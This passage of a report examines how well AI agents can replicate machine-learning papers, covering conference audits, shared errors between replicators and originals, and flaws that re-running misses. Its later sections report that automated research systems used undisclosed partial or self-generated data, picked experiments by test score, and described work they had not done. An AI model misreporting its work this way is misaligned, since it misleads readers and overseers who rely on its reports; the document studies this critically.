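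SAI and the open challenge had similar success rates. Entrants in the challenge fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12% of those attempted, while about 9% of SAI's 92 papers met its threshold of 80% of claims reproduced. The two rates aren't strictly comparable. SAI's threshold was lower, but the challenge's entrants chose their own papers, and several of them could attempt the same one.

### STAI-X: audits with the authors involved

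Neither ICML project required the authors to take part. The organisers of STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference, made them part of the process. Dong and colleagues checked its 36 accepted papers before publication, and a paper with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings. Agents did most of the work, but people made the decisions at each stage:

| Stage | What the agents did | What people decided |
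|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Nothing yet | Authors stated, for each table and figure, what their files could reproduce, how to run them, how long it would take and how closely the results should match |
| First audit | Ran or inspected the code, compared new numbers with the paper, and drafted requests to authors | Reviewers judged whether new figures matched the published ones, and approved requests before authors saw them |
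| Reply | Nothing | Authors repaired their code, supplied missing files or explained what the agent had misunderstood |
| Second audit | Checked the replies and new files, and recommended whether to close each issue | Reviewers made the final decision on each issue |

In the first audit, one agent examined each result for up to 30 minutes. It recorded whether the code had produced fresh output, whether the output matched the paper, and any problems. A second agent checked these findings and separately decided whether the authors needed to do anything, taking into account their checklist, the time available and the conference's rules.

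The audit covered 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables):

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| The check failed to produce output (85 results) | 17 | 68 |
| The check produced output (48 results) | 3 | 45 |

An automatic rule that treated every failed check as a fault would have sent authors 68 unnecessary requests and missed three results whose output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

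Two cases of missing code show why the two questions need separate answers. In one, an experiment would have taken five hours, and the agent had only 30 minutes. The agent would not have needed to contact the authors about the running time alone, but it also found that the core code was missing, so they had to supply it. In the other, the released program covered only one city, but the authors had said so in the checklist, and the agent asked for nothing.

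The audit led to 20 published issues in ten papers. That total overstates how widespread the problems were, because nine of the issues came from one paper. Missing code was the most common problem, appearing in 14 of the 20. It is unclear how much the reviewers changed at this stage. The table's 17 and 3 add up to the 20 published issues, so either the reviewers approved every request the agents made or the reported judgments already include their corrections.

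The reviewers' influence is clearer in the second audit. After all ten teams of authors updated their code, the agents recommended closing 15 issues and keeping five open. Reviewers closed two of those five without asking the authors for anything more. In one, the agent had reported missing code, but a reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the files. In the other, the authors' stored measurements were enough to redraw a figure of running times, and the reviewer accepted this although nobody had measured all the times again. The last three issues were closed after further explanations from the authors and checks by reviewers.

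An issue could be closed without anyone reproducing the result. In six cases, the agent recommended closure after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, even though it couldn't run the full experiment. Time or computing limits also restricted the checks on about half of the 133 results. In the first audit, the agents spent a total of 6.34 hours running commands, an average of less than three minutes per result. That is enough time to find missing files and broken scripts, or to recalculate a table from saved data, but not to repeat most training experiments.

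Dong and colleagues also tested how much the authors' checklists affected the agents. They repeated the first audit on the ten papers that had received issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents judged that authors needed to act on 58% of results with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones.

The lower figure isn't necessarily the more accurate one. A checklist can explain a limitation that would otherwise look like a fault, but it can also lead an agent away from a real problem. All three agents given one checklist followed its instruction to build a table from saved results and never examined how the authors had produced the data. An agent with a blank checklist traced the table back to its source and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Authors know their code better than any auditor, but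 they may not know where their mistakes are, and a checklist lets them decide where the auditor looks first.

Since nobody checked the papers thoroughly by other means, the audit can't show how many errors it missed. The agents' judgments also varied between runs. In the three repeats with completed checklists, they judged that authors needed to act on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results.

MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, used a similar procedure. According to a report by Juncheng Yang, summarised by Dong and colleagues, an agent raised problems with the papers' code, authors fixed or explained them, and the agent checked the replies. For some papers, the agent read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the full training. Reading logs can catch a reported number that doesn't match what the program printed, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

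## Errors that the replicator shares with the original

A match between a new result and the published one makes a claim more believable, but how much more depends on how often a false claim would have produced the same match. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match if true) / P(match if false)

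The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 50% chance of being true therefore has odds of 1, or even odds.

### What a match is worth

Suppose half the claims in a field are true, and a replicator recovers a true result 60% of the time and matches a false one by chance 2% of the time. One match multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.60/0.02, or 30, which raises the probability from 50% to 97%. If another replicator with the same rates also gets a match, the odds rise to 900 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

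We can multiply by 30 again only if the two replicators make errors independently. Suppose that 30% of false claims rest on an error that every replicator repeats, such as a bug in code that they all run. For those claims, a replicator gets the published number 60% of the time, as often as it would for a true claim. The chance of matching a false claim is then 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 19.4%, and a match multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 3.1.

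| Matching replications | Probability of truth, no shared errors | Probability of truth, 30% of false claims rest on a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 97% | 76% |
| Two | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| Many | Approaches 100% | Never passes 77% |

When the replicator shares errors with the original, further matches add almost no evidence that a claim is true. They rule out the few false claims that matched by luck, but claims with the shared error keep passing. If 50 out of 100 claims are true and 15 are false with a shared error, no number of matches can raise the probability that a claim is true above 50/65, or about 77%.

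A miss by this replicator is weak evidence against a claim, with or without shared errors. When there are no shared errors, it misses 98% of false claims but also 40% of true ones, so a miss multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.4. That lowers the probability from 50% to 29%, or from 80% to 62%. Repeated misses may add little evidence, because every replicator will miss if the paper leaves out a setting that nobody could guess.

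The 60% in this example is close to the share of papers that Raff reproduced by hand. The 30% is invented, and no one seems to have measured it directly for research papers. The best evidence comes from software engineering and tests of language models, where researchers have measured how often separate attempts at the same problem go wrong together.

### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from reused artifacts. A re-run repeats any mistake in the original code, and even a re-implementation usually keeps the original data and metric. If some of the satellite photographs in EuroSAT had the wrong labels, a newly written version of SharpZO would still be scored against those labels.

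The paper's description of the method can also lead a replicator to repeat an error. Suppose a paper says that its authors "normalised the images" before training, and they used the average brightness of all the images, including the test set. This gives the model a little information about the test images. A replicator that never sees the original code may well do the same, because the description doesn't say to exclude the test images, and it would then get the same slightly inflated score.

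The models themselves are a third source of shared errors. If an AI system wrote the original experiment and the replicator runs on the same model, or on one trained on similar text, both may make the same mistakes, such as keeping a library's default setting where it doesn't apply, even if they share no code. The risk is probably greatest for results that AI systems produce, because a laboratory may use one model for both the experiment and its replication. The risk is smaller for papers by people, but it remains because models learn to program from code that people wrote.

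Each source of shared error needs a different remedy, so it matters which is the most common. Withholding the code does not prevent errors that come from an ambiguous description, and errors from mislabelled data remain when the model is changed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the answer that most of them give. If each program fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used the same approach for signals.

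Some engineers also argued that a pair of programs would make testing easier, because they could run both on thousands of inputs and assume that an answer was correct whenever the two agreed, without working out the right answers themselves. Automated replication relies on much the same assumption, with the paper as the specification.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to check fifteen geometric conditions in simulated radar data and combine the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

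Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set couldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson reported that the number of joint failures was 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, which implies an expected number of about 126.

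Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those 323 too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Some of the shared faults show how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Several conditions required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check that the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

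About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may more easily catch mistakes that only one programmer makes, so the remaining faults would be disproportionately shared ones. If this is also true of agents, letting them debug for longer would reduce the number of errors but raise the proportion that replicators share.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. One objection was that students aren't professional programmers. However, the student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

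A better objection is that the chosen problem makes joint failures unusually likely. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the interceptor program contains a lot of "or" logic. A condition may be true if any of dozens of sets of radar points satisfies it, so a mistake about one set has no effect when another set makes the condition true. Mistakes therefore show up only on inputs where no other set does so, and those inputs are the same for every program. Bishop estimates that this alone could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and calls the problem "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. But shared failures also limited the gains in a NASA experiment on a navigation program, which had little "or" logic.

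### Why separate attempts fail together

The year before, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had explained why failures could coincide even if programmers worked in complete isolation. It considers all the programs that people might write for a specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. θ might be zero for an easy input and 0.3 for a tricky one.

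The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input. Two programs chosen independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero, and the failures behave as though they were independent, only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The extra 0.01 is the variance.

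The formula also applies with papers in place of inputs. Suppose that agents reach a wrong verdict on 10% of papers on average. If every paper has the same 10% risk, two agents are both wrong on 1% of papers. If instead one paper in ten is hard and has a 55% risk, while the rest have a 5% risk, the average is still 10%, but both agents are wrong on 3.25% of papers.

The effect is larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail about once in 5,000 runs, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer would need seventeen programs to get the risk of a wrong majority below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

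When θ, the share of possible programs that fail on an input, is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of possible programs fail, a majority vote among three will be wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among nine 73% of the time. Polling more agents about a paper that most of them misread would likewise make the wrong verdict look more certain.

The model is too pessimistic in counting every joint failure, because two replicators that both go wrong may get different numbers, and the disagreement would alert a reader. A false match requires the replicator to get the same wrong number as the paper. This is unlikely to happen by accident when the result is a precise measurement, but it is more likely when the result is only a verdict, because two wrong verdicts of "the claim holds" always agree.

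The theory also suggests that a replicator that works very differently from the original could, in principle, fail together with it less often than an independent one would. Bishop explains that Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to two groups that develop programs in different ways, so that an input that is hard for one group may be easy for the other. The chance of a joint failure is then the product of the two groups' failure rates plus the covariance of their θ values. If the covariance is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Bishop describes two programs for a nuclear reactor in which this happened, because one erred only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0.

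### The same test with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. Working from the original specification, 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, each tried to write a version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

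Of 48 programs tested on a million random inputs, 27 made no mistakes. However, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the problem because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raised the expected number of joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

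Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle with a radius of 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different developers made this mistake in all three programming languages.

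A smaller group of failures came from comparing angles, as in 1986. Ron and colleagues blame the specification. They say it doesn't make clear which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the choice matters once the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson had insisted that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification. It can evidently be hard to tell whether two programs share a mistake because the specification was unclear or because their programmers think alike.

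Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, about four-fifths of that reduction comes from outvoting the one program that failed 10,469 times.

Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, which makes θ 18/48, or 38%, for those inputs. A majority vote of three programs is wrong on them 31% of the time, and a vote of five would still be wrong 27% of the time. Choosing a better agent would have worked better than voting, since all 11 programs from Codex passed every test.

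One specification is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, particularly if it is close to a worst case. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve language models wrote five solutions to each problem in each of five programming languages and with each of three prompt styles. Nogueira and colleagues discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of solutions failed.

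On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, and 72% did on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Their baseline treats all the tests within each of these groups as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from tests that are harder for everyone. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on a replication, because the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures these differences in difficulty.

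Nogueira and colleagues also found that a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. With three programs the share was 43%, so adding two more barely helped.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. In one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most shared the fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, without checking how its values were arranged. Two replications can therefore give different wrong numbers because of the same misunderstanding.

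These contest problems are probably easier than most papers in that they have precise descriptions and one right answer, whereas the papers that Liu and colleagues studied specified less than half of what an agent needed. But the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested are older and mostly smaller than those people would use as replicators in late 2026. For example, slow algorithms caused timeouts on one of the problems, but not for the strongest models.

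### When models choose the same wrong answer

Programs that fail the same test may still give different outputs, so multiple-choice questions show more directly how often models agree on a particular wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards, considering only questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

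| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

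More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues found the same in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Goel and colleagues' measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each answer as well as its final choice. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

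The study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, measured something different, so it doesn't necessarily contradict these results. The few questions an accurate model gets wrong are likely to have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. In the programming study, the weaker models shared many simple faults that the stronger ones avoided. As models improve, they may therefore share fewer simple errors, but the errors that remain may be harder for another model to notice.

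Shared errors can also affect the judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. In automated replication, the original author, the replicator and the judge may all be language models, so a misunderstanding that all three share could go unnoticed.

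Repeating a numerical estimate with the same model may improve accuracy very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), fifteen small open models answered 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

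On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently, but around the wrong value. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that, because of this shared error, thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Three rounds of debate between the copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Agreement that agents reach by discussing a paper is therefore poor evidence that they have read it correctly.

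Replication should do better than this, because a replicator runs an experiment and doesn't have to rely on its model's memory. If an agent wrongly predicts that a method will work, the experiment can show otherwise. But the experiment can't correct a mistake in how the agent set it up, and the programming studies found many mistakes of that kind.

### Changing the model, the language or the materials

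The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to make the replicator as different as possible from the original. Nogueira and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with groups of three programs. For each, the table shows the improvement from voting as a share of what would be possible if the programs' errors were independent.

| What varies within the group | Kept the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
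| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helps the most, but more than half of the possible improvement is still lost. The choice of models also matters a lot. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%, while some pairs of weak models gained very little.

A replicator model from a different company may still make the same errors as the original's model. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and, where known, design. This difference is small compared with the average agreement of 42% or 60%. If records of past mistakes exist, it is better to choose a replicator whose mistakes differ from those of the original's model.

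Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. In both the contest problems and the estimation questions, no mixture of models beat the best single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar ability reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but the most accurate model alone was at least as good. These results count against voting more than against replication. If the best model wrote the original experiment, asking it to repeat the work adds little, and a slightly weaker model with different faults may be the better checker.

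Switching programming languages does little by itself to prevent shared errors, because a misunderstanding of the problem, such as one about circles, can produce the same fault in any language. Ron and colleagues found that in 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Bishop similarly reports that language made little difference to the number of common faults in experiments with human programmers.

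A language can help if it makes the model approach the problem differently. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do. For one task, the model produced the same wrong specification in 8 of 30 attempts and the correct one in only 5, so a simple vote would have picked the wrong one.

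For each task, Dai and colleagues built two small artificial languages with different building blocks, so that the model couldn't reuse the structure of its answer in one language for the other. They accepted a specification only if a program could prove that its versions in the two languages meant the same thing. Compared with the best alternative, this increased the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on another. The gains did not persist when they used two languages without requiring them to differ in structure.

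This suggests giving a replicator a different method, not just a different programming language. For instance, it could test a claimed speed-up by counting operations as well as by timing the program. But while a program can prove that two logical formulas are equivalent, it can't prove in the same way that two experiments test the same claim, so a person would probably have to judge whether they do.

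A replicator that doesn't see the original code can't copy a bug from it, though it may make the same mistake independently. Re-running the original code, by contrast, would probably repeat an error like the one in the ICML 2026 paper whose loss function differed between its theory and its code. There seems to be no study that measures how many shared errors withholding the code prevents.

The cost of withholding is clearer. Agents in *RECLAIM* succeeded much less often on papers without released code, though those papers may have been harder anyway. An example with invented rates shows how a less successful replicator can still provide better evidence. Suppose again that half of all claims are true and that a chance match occurs 2% of the time:

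| | Re-running | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that it recovers | 90% | 30% |
| False claims whose error it repeats | 50% | 15% |
| Probability that a claim is true after a match | 66% | 83% |
| Share of all claims that get a match | 68% | 18% |

A match from re-implementation is stronger evidence than a match from re-running the code, but it is much less common, and four out of five claims don't get one. Re-running takes little effort, so it would make sense to do it for every claim to find broken code, and to keep re-implementation for the claims that matter most.

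Using a new model or new code does not fix an ambiguous description. Ambiguous descriptions were the main source of shared faults in most of the early N-version experiments that Bishop reviews. In one, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults the teams made, but 10 of the 18 that survived testing. In another, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote control programs for a nuclear reactor, and every fault found when their finished programs were compared came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements.

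The most successful remedy in these experiments was to correct the specification. In later projects, whenever one team found a problem with it, a coordinator sent every team a revision and checked that they had acted on it. One project that worked this way, on an aircraft's flight controls, had no specification faults left after testing. A replication project could do the same by asking authors to clarify their papers and sending the answers to every replicator. But if the authors answer by describing what their code does, they may pass on its mistakes.

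### What imperfect independence still catches

Shared errors limit what replication can prove, but replication is still useful. Even in the example where 30% of false claims rest on a shared error, the replicator fails to match 81% of false claims. A single match cuts the chance that a claim is false from 50% to 24%. A second match adds little if it comes from a replicator prone to the same errors.

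The experiments with human programmers support this. Bishop reports that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate to about a quarter in the NASA experiment and about a thirteenth in the flight-control experiment, despite the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it doesn't work.

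Replication also has an advantage over voting, because it doesn't have to decide which answer is right. Bishop compares a vote among three programs with a pair that shuts the system down whenever the two disagree. If half of all programs are faulty, and all faulty programs make the same mistake, the vote protects the system 50% of the time. The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, so it protects the system 75% of the time. A replicator that simply reports disagreements to a person works like the pair.

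A disagreement can also reveal a mistake in the published answer, especially if several replicators agree on a different result. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are a small sample, and models can also agree on a misreading. But if replicators that use different models and separately written code all get 71% where a paper reports 79%, the paper deserves a closer look.

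Somebody has to take that closer look, and there could be many cases. Out of 100 claims, half of them false, the replicator with shared errors would confirm 30 true claims and about 10 false ones. It would fail to match the other 60, of which 20 would be true. A person who investigated only the mismatches would have 60 claims to check and would miss the 10 false ones that the replicator confirmed.

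## What re-running leaves unchecked, and how well humans check it

An experiment can produce the same result every time and still not support the paper's claim, because repeating the experiment also repeats any flaw in its design. Conferences rely on human reviewers to find such flaws, and whether agents could take over this work depends partly on how well reviewers do it now.

### A false claim that every re-run confirms

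Suppose a hospital gives researchers two chest scans from each of 5,000 patients, and the researchers train a program to recognise a lung disease. They choose 8,000 of the 10,000 scans at random for training and keep the other 2,000 for testing. The program labels 90% of the test scans correctly, while an older method labels 75% correctly. In their paper, they claim that the new program is better at diagnosing new patients.

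The random choice of scans has spoiled the test. When one of a patient's scans is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. The program has learned to recognise individual patients, perhaps from the shape of their ribs, and remembers which ones were ill. Its score therefore combines two very different results:

| Test scans | Number | New program correct | Older method correct |
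|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's other scan is in the training set | 1,600 | 95% | 75% |
| Patient is new to the program | 400 | 70% | 75% |
| All | 2,000 | 90% | 75% |

The claim is about new patients, and the new program does worse on them than the old method. But re-running the code still gives 90%. So does a run with new random seeds, because any random choice of scans mixes the patients in the same way. An agent that writes its own code will also get about 90% if it follows the paper's instructions and divides the scans at random. A hundred agents could correctly reproduce this number without testing the claim about new patients.

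In this fault, called data leakage, information about the test cases reaches the program during training. To find it, someone has to notice that the researchers split the data by scan instead of by patient. Repeating the test with both of a patient's scans on the same side of the split would lower the score to about 70%. Scans from another hospital would also give a lower score, but a reader might attribute that to different equipment.

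A re-run would also miss other faults in the design. If only 5% of the scans showed the disease, a program that always answered "healthy" would be 95% accurate without finding a single sick patient, so accuracy would be the wrong metric. The researchers might have tuned their own program for weeks and run the older method on its default settings. Even a fair test at one hospital wouldn't support a claim about hospitals in general.

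An agent could check for any of these problems with a few extra runs, but it would have to know where to depart from the paper's procedure. Agents sometimes manage this. At ICML 2026, for example, they found that padding tokens had distorted an evaluation.

### Undisclosed data and the best of several runs

AI systems that carry out whole research projects can introduce faults of this kind themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which each take a research task and produce a finished paper. The test used an invented task that neither system could have seen in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the system has to develop a method for predicting which strings the rule accepts.

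To check whether the systems cheated by using the test data, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test strings. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest cheating. Each system carried out 20 projects.

Neither system trained on the test data. But in five projects, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. It reported 100% accuracy in three of these projects and 97% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory also used partial or self-generated data in two projects and didn't disclose it in either paper. According to its logs, it created a synthetic dataset in one of them to speed up training or prototyping.

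A second test examined how the systems decide which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using validation data, which they set aside for the purpose, and look at the test score only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. If the systems had followed the rule, the reversal would not have changed their choices.

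| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Not every changed choice shows bias, because a person might distrust an experiment whose test score was far below its validation score. But choosing the experiment with the worst validation score half the time is hard to defend.

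Choosing which run to report by its test score can make a worthless method look useful. Suppose a system runs the method ten times, and chance makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best run will score about 2.3 points above the method's true average, and if the paper reports only that run, readers will mistake the difference for an improvement.

The systems also made some careless choices. Agent Laboratory, asked to pick four of 20 datasets, took the first four listed in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 picked datasets from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best existing scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally good metrics, the systems' choices depended on which came first in the instructions, but the researchers found no sign that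 either system picked the metric that made its results look better.

Shah presented the study at a conference on research integrity in May 2026, and press accounts of his talk are harsher than the paper. Library Learning Space (2026), reposting the start of an article from *Science*, reports that the systems made up data and ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* adds that they fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper shows that the systems made up datasets, actually ran experiments on them, and favored high test scores. It doesn't show that either system invented a result because an experiment had failed.

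Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems carry warnings that humans need to oversee every stage. Both systems used models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Which faults need the full log

Re-running code works best for catching invented numbers, because the code won't produce them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Beel and colleagues, who found incorrect or hallucinated numbers in four of seven manuscripts from autonomous research.

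An undisclosed change of dataset is harder to find. Re-running the system's code loads the same substitute data and returns the same 100% score. An agent that re-implements the method from the paper will use the full dataset, score no more than about 80%, and report a mismatch, but it would have to read the original code to find the cause.

If a paper reports the best of ten runs, re-running it with the original seed reproduces the lucky score. Several new seeds give an average about 2.3 points lower, but only a log of all ten runs would show whether the authors chose their best run or did a single run and got lucky. New seeds may not be enough if the system compared many methods on the same test set, because the winning method may suit the quirks of those test cases, which only new test data would reveal.

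Re-running a paper's experiments cannot show that a system picked easy datasets, because the paper doesn't mention the ones the system passed over. A replicator could try the method on harder datasets, but someone would have to read the log to find out how the system chose.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs help. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 AI-run projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the faulty ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

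| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports 53.7% with only the paper and 81.5% with logs and code for a 2026 version of the study, so the gap has, if anything, widened. Luo and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

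The auditor's alarms would still be unreliable in practice. With the logs and code, the auditor found 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. If one project in five had the fault, about 60% of its alarms would be false. Luo and colleagues also edited the code and logs to plant faults that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, such as data leakage. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

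Newer models produce papers with similar problems. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with US national laboratories, gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 resulting papers had integrity defects. Inc. Russia reports that in most cases the models described work they hadn't done. Some papers also contained figures that contradicted the models' logs. A re-run might expose those figures, but comparing the paper with the log would take far less work.

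OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. It also judged the papers, and since models tend to favour work like their own, its lead may be exaggerated. Human scientists agreed with Astra's verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases, so the count of 114 is also uncertain.

### Two reproducible papers that experts rejected

A paper can report its results honestly, keep complete logs, and still draw the wrong conclusion from its experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed this in the CRUX project, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to processors and the internet. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's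 work as a conference submission.

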